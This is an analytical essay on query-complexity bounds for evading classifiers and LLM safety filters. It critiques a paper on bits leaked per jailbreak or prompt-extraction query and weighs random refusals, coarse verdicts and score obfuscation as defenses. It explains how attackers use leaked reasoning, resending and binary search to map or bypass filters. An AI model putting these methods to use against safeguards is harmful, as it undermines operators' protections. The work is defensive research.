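| Nearest neighbour, more dimensions | at least order m | conjectured |
| One cap of errors | order d, both necessary and sufficient | proved |
| Several caps in independent random positions | at least order d | depends on a conjecture |
| Quadratic network with a 1% error rate | at least order d | conjectured |
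| Quadratic network, attack | order d² may be enough | suggested |

"Order m" and "order d" leave out constant factors, so these results don't give the number of queries needed against any particular filter. The proved lower bounds also apply only to an attacker who wants to do nearly as well as one with full knowledge, rather than half as well.

In both examples, the task is much easier for an attacker who needs only one mistake. On the two lines, a fixed share of the points lie close to a mistake however large m is, so an attacker who tries random points should soon find one. If the classifier gets a cap wrong that covers 1% of one of two equally likely spheres, an attacker who tries random points on both spheres finds a mistake after about 200 queries on average, whatever the number of dimensions. The high counts come from having to fool the classifier on a large share of all inputs.

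A nearest-neighbour classifier for the concentric spheres might also need a number of training examples that grows faster than exponentially with d, according to Głuch and Urbanke.

### What an error rate of one in a million guarantees

Głuch and Urbanke's Theorem 4 gives an actual number of queries. It applies to classifiers that make few errors on ordinary inputs but that an attacker with full knowledge could often fool. Let δ be the ordinary error rate and η the adversarial risk. The theorem also requires the errors to be unpredictable: for any particular input within the attacker's reach, the chance that training produces a classifier that gets it wrong must be at most C · δ. Then the attacker needs at least

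log₂(η / (3Cδ))

queries.

The proof again bounds β. For any plan the attacker fixes in advance, each changed input is an error with probability at most about Cδ, so on average the plan fools the classifier on at most about that share of inputs. The plan succeeds only if the share reaches η/2. By Markov's inequality, this happens in at most a fraction of about 2Cδ/η of cases, so β is at most about 2Cδ/η. The rest of the proof follows from the doubling bound, with some rounding.

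If the error rate is 10⁻⁶, the adversarial risk is 0.5 and C = 1, the formula gives log₂ 166,667, or about 17.3. The theorem therefore rules out an attack with 17 queries, but not one with 18.

Each tenfold cut in the classifier's error rate raises the guaranteed minimum number of queries by only 3.3. In an experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite, a quadratic network with 500 input dimensions had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and an adversarial risk of one half. With C = 1, this guarantees only that an attacker needs at least 64 queries. A guarantee of 1,000 queries would require an error rate of around 10⁻³⁰².

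Assuming C = 1 also favors the defender. If inputs near the real data are 1,000 times as likely to be errors as the error rate suggests, the guarantee falls from 17.3 queries to 7.4. If every classifier trained for the task gets the same inputs wrong, C can be as high as 1/δ and the guarantee disappears. An attacker could then train a similar classifier, find its mistakes and use them against the target without querying it first. Attacks often transfer between separately trained networks, so a real filter's β may be much higher than its error rate suggests.

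### Measured attacks and the lower bounds

Liu and colleagues' best attack took a median of 36 queries when it fooled a standard image classifier. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also reports attacks limited to 50 queries per image. Preparation uses about 15 of those queries on standard classifiers and about 25 on classifiers trained to resist attack.

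Attacks on text classifiers have taken more queries. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) allowed its attack up to 1,000 queries per text and cites averages of 750 and 1,130 for earlier attacks on a film-review classifier. Its own attack also used the classifier's probabilities, so an attacker who gets only yes-or-no verdicts would probably need more queries.

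The 17 queries from Theorem 4 and the median of 36 measure different things, although the numbers look close. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker, who is much stronger than any real one, sends one set of queries and then has a plan for every input, while the measured attacks start again with each new image or text. A measured count is what one method needed, and a better method may need fewer queries. The lower bound holds for every method, but possibly no attack comes close to it.

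To use the doubling bound, a defender needs a trustworthy value for β, which is hard to get by testing. By Srivastava's formula, 10,000 failed attempts in a row show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million failed attempts. Even then, the result covers only attempts chosen the way the testers chose theirs, whereas β is the success rate of the best possible plan. And even if β were one in a million, the doubling bound would guarantee only that an attacker needs at least 20 queries for a 90% chance of success.

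## Leaked bits per query in language models

The doubling bound starts from the blind success rate, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, start from how much each reply from a language model reveals about whether an attack succeeds. They divide the information an attacker needs by the information one reply reveals to get a minimum number of queries. Kaneko began to wonder about the risk when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released models that display their reasoning, according to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where both researchers work.

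The paper's experiment suggests that attacks take far fewer queries when a model shows more than its answer. But the paper's formula for the minimum number of queries is wrong for yes-or-no outcomes, and the error is dangerous for defenders because an attacker can need fewer queries than the formula gives.

### The proposed bound

Let Z be everything the attacker sees after one query. Z always includes the text of the answer, and may also include the reasoning the model wrote before answering and the probabilities it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). Let T be what the attacker wants to find out, which is whether the attack succeeds in the case of a jailbreak, but can be a whole hidden text in other attacks.

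The leak per query is the mutual information I(Z;T), the average number of bits that one reply reveals about T. Theorem 1 states that an attacker who wants an error probability of at most ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. If different queries leak different amounts, the theorem uses the largest. With a leak of 0.1 bits and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 100 queries, and doubling the leak halves that number. Theorem 2 states that an attacker can achieve roughly the same number, so the bound could not be much higher.

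MBZUAI presents the result as a budget. A company that wants to show more in each reply could compensate by allowing fewer queries per hour.

### From a thousand queries to a few dozen

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions to a model, obtain harmful output, and recover text that they had trained a model to forget. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

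The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities, the answer with the reasoning, or all three. An attempt to recover hidden text counted as successful if the result scored at least 0.80 on a measure of overlap with the original. A jailbreak counted as successful if an automatic classifier flagged the reply as harmful. A flagged reply may still be useless to an attacker, so getting a useful one could take more queries.

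Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when token probabilities were also shown, and a few dozen when the full reasoning was shown. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper also describes the effect of showing both signals as roughly one order of magnitude, and elsewhere as a fall from thousands of queries to tens. The experiment capped queries at 2,000, so it could not have recorded a typical count much above a thousand.

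The researchers got GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models to produce reasoning by asking them to think step by step. That request may change how a model responds to an attack, as well as what the attacker sees, so it may itself account for part of the fall.

Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. The average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 for adaptive attacks, and from −0.32 to 0.26 for an attack that ignored earlier replies.

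Making the models' output less random reduced the estimated leak and raised the number of queries an attacker needed, with slopes still near −1. The paper calls this an exponential rise in the attacker's effort, but a slope of −1 means the effort only doubles when the leak halves.

### Cases that contradict Theorem 1

Suppose T is equally likely to be yes or no, and each reply reveals it exactly. Each reply then leaks one bit, so one query is enough. But the formula gives ten queries at ε = 0.001 and 20 at ε = 0.000001.

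The formula also fails when replies are unreliable. Suppose each reply is a verdict on T that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Each reply then leaks 0.531 bits, so the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries for an error probability of 0.001. But an attacker who takes the majority of nine verdicts has an error probability of only 0.0009. An attacker who stops as soon as one answer leads by four needs only five queries on average.

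| Wrong verdicts | Bits per verdict | Minimum by Theorem 1 | Majority vote, enough | Stopping at a fixed lead, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 84 | 55 | 22 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 1,380 | about 950 | about 350 |

All figures are for an error of at most 0.001. At a 10% error rate, a defender who relied on the theorem might allow 18 queries and expect the attacker to fail, although nine are enough for the attacker to succeed.

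The theorem is also supposed to hold for any initial probability of T. If only 1% of attacks can succeed, an attacker who always guesses "no" is right 99% of the time without sending a query. Yet the formula gives a minimum of 54 queries for an error of 5%, even if every reply reveals T exactly.

### How the proof misuses Fano's inequality

Theorem 1 and its proof are the same in the October 2025 preprint and the final conference version. The final version adds an assumption about how replies are distributed, but only for targets with more than two values.

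The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain someone can still be after making a guess that is usually right. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by imagining how to remove that uncertainty. First ask whether the guess is right. If the error probability is ε, the answer is worth H(ε) bits, where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability ε, find the true value among the K − 1 others. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most

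H(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1).

When T has only two values, the last term is zero because ruling out a wrong guess leaves only the right answer. If both values are equally likely, the attacker has to gather at least 1 − H(ε) bits in total, which is 0.989 bits at ε = 0.001 and never more than one bit. This bound is correct but weak, since it requires only two queries at a 10% error rate.

Kaneko and Baldwin begin with the correct inequality, which says that H(ε) is at least H(T) − N · I after N queries. They then observe that H(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε), which is also true for any ε below one half. Together, these facts show only that

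N · I > H(T) − log₂(1/ε).

At ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 1 − 10 = −9, so the inequality gives no useful bound. The proof instead concludes that N · I is at least log₂(1/ε), which would require the attacker to obtain ten bits of information about a one-bit fact.

Another step fails when the attacker adapts, because the theorem measures the leak using the attacker's beliefs before the first query, and a query can leak more once those beliefs have changed. In a binary search, a query a quarter of the way up the scale leaks 0.81 bits if it comes first, but a full bit if it follows a refusal at the midpoint. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this problem when queries depend on earlier answers. It can be avoided by using each query's channel capacity, which is the most the query can leak under any beliefs.

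### The sequential test and what it costs

The procedure behind Theorem 2 is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The attacker compares two explanations, for example "T is yes" and "T is no". After each reply, the attacker multiplies the odds of the first explanation against the second by the ratio of the reply's probability under the first to its probability under the second. The attacker stops when the odds reach (1 − ε)/ε in favor of either one.

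When 10% of verdicts are wrong, each verdict changes the odds by a factor of nine. An error of 0.001 requires odds of 999 to 1, so a lead of three (729 to 1) is too small and a lead of four (6,561 to 1) is enough. The last column of the table uses this test. *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) notes that when there are two fully specified explanations, no test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average.

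The cost depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average amount by which one reply shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the true explanation. Wald's bound on the average number of queries is

(1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε) / D.

If 10% of verdicts are wrong, D is 2.54 bits, and the bound at ε = 0.001 is 3.9 queries. *On Optimal Quantization in Sequential Detection* (2021) gives a version of the bound for observations reduced to a few categories. The numerator still depends only on the error probabilities, so hiding detail raises the bound only by reducing D.

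This approach also works for adaptive queries. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, shows that the total divergence between two explanations is the sum, over query types, of the average number of queries sent times the divergence per query. This holds even if the attacker uses earlier replies to choose each query and decide when to stop. Replacing I with the largest divergence of any query therefore turns Theorem 1 into a valid bound of Wald's form. If one reply can settle the question, that divergence is infinite and the bound is zero, so it no longer contradicts a single-query attack.

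Kaneko and Baldwin do mention the divergence, but they relate it to mutual information incorrectly. They state that, for equally likely outcomes,

I(Z;T) = ½ (D + D′),

where D′ is the divergence with the two explanations swapped, and conclude that D and I differ by a factor of at most two. Mutual information actually compares each explanation's predictions with the average of the two, which is less far away than the other explanation. By an inequality in Scarlett and Cevher's guide, I is at most a quarter of D + D′.

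When 10% of verdicts are wrong, the true leak is 0.531 bits, while the divergences D and D′ are both 2.54 bits. The stated identity would make the mutual information I 2.54 bits as well, but a fact with two possible values can provide at most 1 bit. D is 4.8 times the true leak at this error rate and 7.1 times at a 1% error rate, and the ratio grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The appendix uses the symbol for mutual information to mean the divergence, so its proof concerns a different quantity from the one in the theorem.

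Theorem 2 still holds as a loose upper limit when T is a yes-or-no variable with even odds. The same guide implies that D and D′ are each at least 2I. For small ε, the sequential test therefore needs at most about half the minimum number of queries in Theorem 1, so the two theorems contradict each other.

### Recovering a hidden text

Fano's inequality is much more useful when T has many possible values. If T is equally likely to be any of K texts, Kaneko and Baldwin correctly derive

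N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T).

Suppose a developer protects a model with a random string of 100 characters from an alphabet of 64. Identifying the string takes 600 bits. If each reply leaks at most half a bit, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of recovering it needs at least 1,186 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin note that this bound is more than log₂(1/ε)/I for large K, and use the shorter formula in every case. The shorter formula is valid here but gives only 14 queries. The correct bound depends mainly on the 600 bits and very little on the confidence. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99.9% increases it from 1,078 queries to 1,197.

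The bound needs two adjustments for the texts in the experiment. First, real instructions are written in ordinary language, so some texts are far more likely than others and an attacker needs fewer bits than log₂ K. Second, the attacker needs only 80% overlap. Scarlett and Cevher's version of the bound for approximate recovery divides K by the largest number of texts for which one guess would count as a success. If one guess counted as a success for 2^150 of the 2^600 strings, the minimum would fall from 1,186 queries to 889.

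When T is continuous, such as a hidden number, and the range and tolerance are fixed, the bound in Kaneko and Baldwin's inequality approaches a constant as ε becomes small. This is because locating a number to within a given distance takes a limited amount of information. Kaneko and Baldwin again claim that log₂(1/ε) dominates, but their inequality doesn't grow that way under these conditions.

Gu and Xu's formula for noisy binary search has separate terms for the queries needed to identify the target and the queries needed to be confident in the answer. The identification term is divided by the channel capacity, and the confidence term by a divergence. *Bits Leaked per Query* instead divides the numerator of the confidence term by the denominator of the identification term.

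### Success is not a single hidden fact

The proof of Theorem 1 treats T as fixed before the attack and counts the attack as a failure if the attacker's final guess about T is wrong. This is the wrong measure for a jailbreak, because an attacker who learns that no version of a request will succeed has guessed correctly but obtained nothing. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) separates attackers who want to infer information from those who want to force a particular output, and applies its information bound to the first group.

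An attacker who learns nothing can also succeed by retrying, and the number of attempts needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed probability of failure. If each attempt works independently with a probability of 1%, 1,375 attempts are enough for a 99.9999% chance of success. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker who gets almost no information needs roughly 1/ε queries, which would be a million for the same chance of success.

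Elsewhere in the paper, T is a label computed from the model's reply. If Z includes that reply, Z determines T, so the leak equals the entropy of T. Showing the attacker anything more, such as token probabilities or reasoning, can't increase the leak, which would be larger only if successes were less rare.

An attacker who simply retries, never using a reply to choose the next query, could produce a pattern much like the one in the experiment. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, the average number of queries falls from 1,000 to 33, and the entropy of the success label rises from 0.011 to 0.194 bits. The slope between those points is about −1.2. The measured slopes are closer to −1, but a slope near −1 is not enough to confirm the theorem.

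The slope also doesn't test the formula's numerator. The slope would still be −1 if the true number of queries were a quarter of what the formula predicts at every level of leakage, which is roughly the case for the sequential test with very noisy verdicts. The regressions show how the number of queries varies with the leak, but not how it varies with ε.

### Estimating the leak with a trained network

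Nobody can calculate I(Z;T) directly for a language model's replies, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to estimate it. The network scores how well a reply fits a success label. The more clearly its scores separate real pairs from mismatched ones, the higher the estimate. They used three formulas to turn the scores into bits and kept the highest result.

In principle, each formula gives a lower bound on the leak, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. If the network misses a pattern that an attacker could use, the estimated leak is too low and the predicted number of queries is too high. Kaneko and Baldwin call their choice conservative, but for a defender it is the opposite. Choosing the highest of three noisy estimates can also push the result above the true value, so it may not be a lower bound either. Kaneko and Baldwin acknowledge that the estimates are approximations.

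In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) found an error in the original proof that MINE, one of the three methods, becomes accurate with a moderate number of samples. MINE's estimate depends on an average that very rare outcomes can dominate, and a sample may contain none of them.

They also prove a limit on every method that makes no assumptions about the data. With N samples, a lower bound on the leak that holds with 99% confidence can almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 natural units of information, or about 27 bits for 1,000 samples. The limit doesn't matter when T is yes or no, because the leak then can't exceed one bit, but it prevents these methods from certifying a leak of several hundred bits about a hidden text.

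### No count for a bare verdict

Even the most restrictive setting in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment shows the attacker the full answer. A refusal in ordinary language can vary in wording, explain the reason or include part of what the attacker asked for. Kaneko and Baldwin did not test a filter that hides all of this by returning only "refused" or "allowed".

An attacker who sees the full answer can ignore everything except whether the model refused, so the best attack using full answers needs no more queries than the best attack using only refusal signals. But the experiment measured particular methods, and a better one might need far fewer than a thousand queries in either setting. The thousand queries are therefore neither a minimum nor an estimate for an attacker who sees only refusal signals.

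## Adding random refusals to the verdicts

A defender can make verdicts less informative by getting some wrong on purpose. Only false refusals are safe, so the filter refuses everything its rule refuses and also a random share q of the inputs its rule allows. This is like the half-lie version of Ulam's game, except that chance decides which answers are false.

### How much a one-sided error hides

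An "allowed" verdict is still always true, but a refusal may come from the rule or from the noise. Suppose that, as far as the attacker can tell, the rule allows the next query with probability a. The filter then allows it with probability a(1 − q), so the verdict has an entropy of H(a(1 − q)). Someone who knew the rule could predict the verdict on any input that the rule refuses, but would still face H(q) bits of uncertainty about each input that it allows. On average the attacker therefore learns

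H(a(1 − q)) − a · H(q)

bits. At q = 1/2, the attacker does best with queries that the rule allows 40% of the time, which give 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. An even split would give 0.311. Choosing the best a for any given q leads to the channel capacity,

log₂(1 + (1 − q) · q^(q/(1 − q))).

The table shows how this affects an attacker trying to find one limit among a million possibilities when each query gets a new random draw. The last column gives the average number of times an ordinary user has to send a harmless request before the filter accepts it.

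| Allowed inputs refused at random | Bits per verdict, at most | Attacker's queries, at least about | Ordinary user's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.960 | 21 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.763 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.322 | 62 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.055 | 365 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.0053 | 3,756 | 100 |

Randomly refusing half of the inputs the filter should allow only triples the minimum number of signals an attacker needs, because an "allowed" verdict is still always correct and the attacker needs only one to classify that input. If half of all verdicts were wrong in both directions, the attacker would learn nothing.

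The reweighting method for symmetric errors also works here, with a different update. After an "allowed" verdict, the attacker rules out every limit below the strength just sent. After a refusal, the attacker multiplies the probability of every limit at or above that strength by q, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

Plain repetition takes about twice the minimum number of queries. At q = 1/2, the attacker runs an ordinary binary search but sends each input up to ten times, stopping at the first "allowed". This takes about 120 queries on average and finds the limit with 99% probability. At q = 0.9, the attacker must send each input up to 66 times, and the search takes about 760 queries.

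### What ordinary users pay

Ordinary users get the same random refusals as attackers. At q = 1/2, an ordinary user has to send twice as many requests, while the attacker's minimum rises by a factor of 3.1. At q = 0.9, the factors are 10 and 18. The attacker's factor is never more than about 1.9 times the user's, however much noise the defender adds. The attacker can also automate resending, whereas most ordinary users would give up long before the tenth attempt.

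Random refusals at a rate customers would tolerate hardly affect the attacker. Adding them at a rate of 1% to a filter with the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* would make refusals about 21 times as common but raise the attacker's minimum only from 20 queries to 21.

### When one success is enough

These figures are for finding the exact limit, and evasion is often easier. An attacker can learn nothing from refusals and just keep trying. Random refusals then multiply the number of attempts needed by 1/(1 − q), as they do for an ordinary user. If 1 in 10,000 blind attempts would succeed without noise, a 90% chance of success takes about 23,000 attempts without noise, 46,000 at q = 1/2 and 230,000 at q = 0.9.

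For an attacker who does learn from the verdicts, the doubling bound also changes. Whatever the filter's rule is, an "allowed" verdict has a probability of at most 1 − q and a refusal has a probability of at most 1. Each verdict can therefore multiply the chance of finding an input that the rule allows by at most 2 − q:

success ≤ β · (2 − q)^N.

With β at one in a million, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of success needs at least 20 verdicts without noise, 34 at q = 1/2 and 144 at q = 0.9.

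An attacker can even ignore the noise. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, q is 1/2, and the attacker runs an ordinary 20-query binary search that treats every refusal as genuine. Some false refusals will send the search too low, but the strongest input that gets through is still, on average, 60% as strong as the average limit. The defender has then refused half of all legitimate requests to reduce this attacker's strength by 40%, without forcing any extra queries.

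The defender could spare most users from random refusals by adding noise only near the filter's threshold. A patent titled *Device for optically scanning a record carrier* describes such a design for copy protection. Its detector measures how strongly a recording carries a hidden mark. It always reports the mark when the strength is above a threshold, and answers at random when the strength is just below it. A filter built this way would randomly refuse only inputs that scored just below its refusal threshold, and few ordinary users send such inputs.

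Random refusals in a band just below the limit protect only that band. Suppose the band covers 1,000 strengths on a scale of a million. Every false refusal happens inside the band, so an ordinary binary search can't end below it. After 20 queries, the attacker has an input within 1,000 steps of the limit, or 0.1% of the scale, without correcting any errors.

### Fresh noise and persistent noise

All of this assumes fresh noise, where the filter makes a new random choice for every query, so the attacker can resend the same input until the true answer becomes clear. A defender can prevent that with persistent noise, where the filter makes one random choice per input and reuses it. For example, the filter could combine each input with a secret key and use the result to decide whether to refuse it. Anthropic's filters already behave somewhat like this, since a refused request is usually refused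 again when resent, although the company doesn't describe those refusals as random.

Persistent noise forces the attacker to try nearby inputs instead of repeating the same one. On a scale of a million strengths, an attacker who would have sent one input ten times can send ten neighbouring strengths once each. If the filter allows any of them, the limit is at least as high as the strength it allowed. The number of queries stays about the same until the search has narrowed to a few dozen strengths. The attacker loses a little precision, because the noise may permanently block the inputs just below the limit. The strongest input that gets through is on average one step below the limit at q = 1/2 and nine steps below it at q = 0.9.

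Braverman and Mossel found a similar pattern in a harder problem, ranking n items by comparing them in pairs (*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, 2007). Each comparison may be wrong in either direction, and repeating it gives the same answer. No method can reliably recover the exact order, because only one comparison directly tests two neighbouring items, and it may be wrong. But the ranking that best fits the answers is close to the true one. With high probability, the average item is out of place by at most a constant number of positions, and the worst-placed item by at most a constant multiple of log n.

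Finding this ranking takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, as does sorting with reliable answers. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. The exponent in Braverman and Mossel's running time contains 1/γ⁴, where γ is the probability that a comparison is correct, minus one half. That factor is about 39 when 10% of comparisons are wrong and 10,000 when 40% are. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020), which adapts the method to train classifiers, identifies the running time as its main limitation. An attacker looking for a single limit avoids this problem, because a computer can easily track a million probabilities.

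Persistent noise is most effective when the attacker has few alternatives. If the rule allows only one useful input, noise at q = 1/2 has a 1 in 2 chance of blocking it permanently. If the rule allows ten, and the filter decides on each independently, the chance of blocking them all is 1 in 1,024. Persistent noise also affects ordinary users, who have to rephrase a harmless request if the noise blocks it, because resending it gets the same refusal.

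### Randomness drawn once and kept secret

The attacker gets around persistent noise by moving to a neighbouring input, so a defender might give every input in a neighbourhood the same answer. Głuch and Urbanke analyze such a defense in their Theorem 3. The defense can be added to any binary classifier and uses a method from their earlier paper, *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019).

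The defender divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. In one version the cells are cubes, and the defender shifts the whole grid once by a secret random amount. A small change to an input can then alter its label only by moving it across a cell wall, and the attacker doesn't know where the walls are. Each cell must be small enough that it doesn't contain ordinary inputs from both classes. If the classes are at least a distance ε apart, a cube in d dimensions can have sides of at most ε/√d, because its diagonal is √d times its side. The walls therefore get closer together as the number of dimensions grows.

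The theorem guarantees that the new classifier makes at most twice as many errors on ordinary inputs as the old one. An attacker who may move each input by up to ε′ needs a number of queries of at least the order of

ε / (√d · ε′).

This is a small number for most realistic inputs. Suppose the attacker may move an input by 1% of the distance between the classes. With 100 dimensions, the formula gives 10 queries, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. With the 150,000 dimensions of a typical test photograph, it gives 0.26, which is no guarantee. To get a figure of 100 for such photographs, the defender would have to assume that the attacker can move an input by at most 1/38,700 of that distance.

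Głuch and Urbanke present the result as evidence that generic defenses of this kind are possible. They write that a defense whose guarantee grew exponentially with d would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness, but the guarantee in Theorem 3 shrinks as d grows. The theorem also limits only the total number of errors, so the defense could accept some harmful inputs that the original classifier would have refused, which is unacceptable for a safety filter.

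### Tests against attackers who see scores

Most recent tests of randomized defenses use image classifiers that return a numerical score for every possible label, which gives attackers far more information than a verdict. The attacker changes an image slightly, checks whether the correct label's lead over the runner-up has shrunk, and keeps the change if it has. Randomized defenses are meant to hide whether the lead has shrunk.

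Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested several defenses on 1,000 photographs that the undefended models had labelled correctly. The attacker could send up to 2,500 queries per photograph. Without a defense, the attack reduced one standard model's accuracy from 100% to 1.6%. With random noise added to every input, accuracy fell to 46% or 53%, depending on the amount of noise. Even without an attack, the noise made the model mislabel 2.6% or 4.2% of the photographs.

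Fu and colleagues' own defense leaves the label alone but distorts the reported lead, so that an attacker's real progress often looks like a setback. They built one version that chooses between two distortions at random and another that chooses by a fixed rule. The two versions were within about two percentage points of each other in every test. They still recommend the fixed rule, because an attacker who knows about the random version can resend an image until two different scores appear. The higher score always comes from the distortion that preserves the direction of progress, so the attacker can follow it and ignore the other. None of the attacks they tested repeated queries this way, which explains why the random version did so well.

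An attacker can see both scores by repeating the query a few times. When the scores are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, one for the first score and two more for the other. Fu and colleagues incorrectly calculate the average as five. They also object to random answers on the more practical ground that a service should not normally give different answers to the same input.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) rejects randomness because attackers can average it away or overcome it by sending more queries. Its defense calculates misleading scores deterministically. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the defender returns the true score with some probability and a misleading one otherwise, and the attack is hardest when the defender always returns a misleading score.

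They compared it with randomized defenses on small photographs from CIFAR-10, allowing 1,000 queries per image. The table shows results for two of the attacks they used. Square Attack alters square patches of an image, and BruSLeAttack changes a limited number of pixels.

| Defense | Square Attack, success | BruSLeAttack, success | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% | none |
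| Random noise on the input | 81% | 83% | 1 point |
| Random noise on the output | 64% | 69% | 0.6 points |
| Random scaling of the scores | 47% | 52% | none |
| Misleading scores, no randomness | 31% | 39% | none |

Adding noise to the input did not slow BruSLeAttack at all. Javeri and colleagues also tried an attack that averages ten answers at each step to overcome randomness. On a larger model, it succeeded on 36% of images protected by random scaling and 24% of those protected by their own defense. Their defense always gives the same answer, so averaging only wastes the attacker's queries. It is fairer to compare the defenses by the best attack on each. In the paper's adaptive tests, the best attack succeeded on 36% of images protected by random scaling and 30% of those protected by the new defense. But in the main experiment, an ordinary version of Square Attack succeeded on 34% of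 images protected by the new defense, so the new defense's real advantage over random scaling may be smaller.

Neither paper's results apply to a filter that returns only a verdict, because both defenses leave the label unchanged. Fu and colleagues state that their defense neither helps nor hurts against an attacker who sees only labels.

### Watermark detectors with yes-or-no answers

Digital watermark detectors are a closer comparison. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in a picture or recording, and a copying device might refuse any file in which its detector finds one. The detector outputs only "present" or "absent". An attacker who can freely test altered files can use these outputs to work out the pattern and subtract it, which researchers call a sensitivity attack.

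Venkatesan and Jakubowski (2005) proposed a detector that uses secret coin flips to choose which parts of the file to examine. It makes several estimates this way and takes their median. They concluded that randomization was necessary to defend against this kind of attack. El Choubassi and Moulin (2006), in *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness*, studied how much randomization worsens ordinary detection.

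A year later, the same two researchers reported a successful attack on such detectors in *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (2007). They gave a general method in *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009), which considers detectors with an exponentially large number of possible random choices. The attack reduces each randomized detector to an equivalent one with no randomness, and both have the same weaknesses.

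The simplest case is a detector that randomizes its answer anew for each query. For any given file, it answers "present" with some fixed probability, which an attacker can estimate by asking repeatedly. The files where that probability is one half form a boundary, and the attacker can search for it much as if the answers weren't random. The randomness doesn't remove the boundary, but it does mean that each measurement takes more queries.

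A companion paper, *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, models the attack. The attacker uses binary search to find where the answer changes along one line of test files, then repeats this along other lines. With L searches of K queries each, the attack takes K · L queries. The attacker also starts each search at a random point, so errors that would otherwise be identical vary between searches and the attacker can average them out.

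El Choubassi and Moulin then tried to make the detector reveal less by changing the formula it uses to score files, rather than by adding coin flips. The new formula is slightly wrong for real images. In their example, the attacker needs about eight times as many measurements to estimate the watermark with the same precision. For a watermark with 1,000 components, their upper limit on the detector's error rate rises only from 0.09% to 0.14%. To get an eightfold increase from random refusals, a filter would have to refuse about three-quarters of the requests it should allow. The watermark figures are calculated for an idealized model, and an attacker with enough queries still recovers the watermark.

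## Telling the attacker less: from scores to verdicts to silence

With verdict coarsening, a defender tells the user less but keeps every verdict correct, whereas random refusals make verdicts less reliable. Many filters compute a numerical risk score for each input. The operator can show users that score, the kind of rule they broke, only "refused" or "allowed", or nothing at all.

### How many bits each answer can carry

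If a user can tell k different answers apart, one answer carries at most log₂ k bits. It carries that much only when all k answers are equally likely and the filter makes no random errors. N queries can produce at most k^N transcripts, so the doubling bound becomes

success ≤ β · k^N.

The last column of the table applies this to an attacker who has a blind success rate β of one in a million and wants a 90% chance of success.

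| What the user sees | Distinguishable answers | Bits per answer, at most | Queries, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with five decimal places | 100,001 | 16.6 | 2 |
| Score in whole percentages | 101 | 6.7 | 3 |
| Verdict with a category | 7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Bare verdict | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

The seven answers in the third row come from Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*. They are "allowed", a refusal with no category, and a refusal in each of five policy areas: cyber harm, biological harm, building competing AI models, extracting the model's reasoning, and general harms.

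In practice, an attacker learns much less from the category than the table allows, because people who ask about biology already expect a refusal to fall under biology. If an attacker is 95% sure of the category in advance, learning it adds at most 0.4 bits to a refusal, compared with 2.6 bits if all six possibilities were equally likely. The category may be far more useful to an ordinary user who can't see what was wrong with a request. A score gives new information even to an attacker who is certain of refusal, because they can't predict its exact value. This is consistent with Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment, in which attacks took far fewer queries once token probabilities or reasoning were visible.

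### Why the last bit is hard to remove

An operator can easily stop showing a filter's score and give only the verdict, but hiding the verdict is much harder because the attacker can often infer it from the result. Someone who asks for a computer program can see whether one arrives and test whether it works by running it. An email service could discard spam without telling the sender, but a spammer with a test account will notice which messages are missing.

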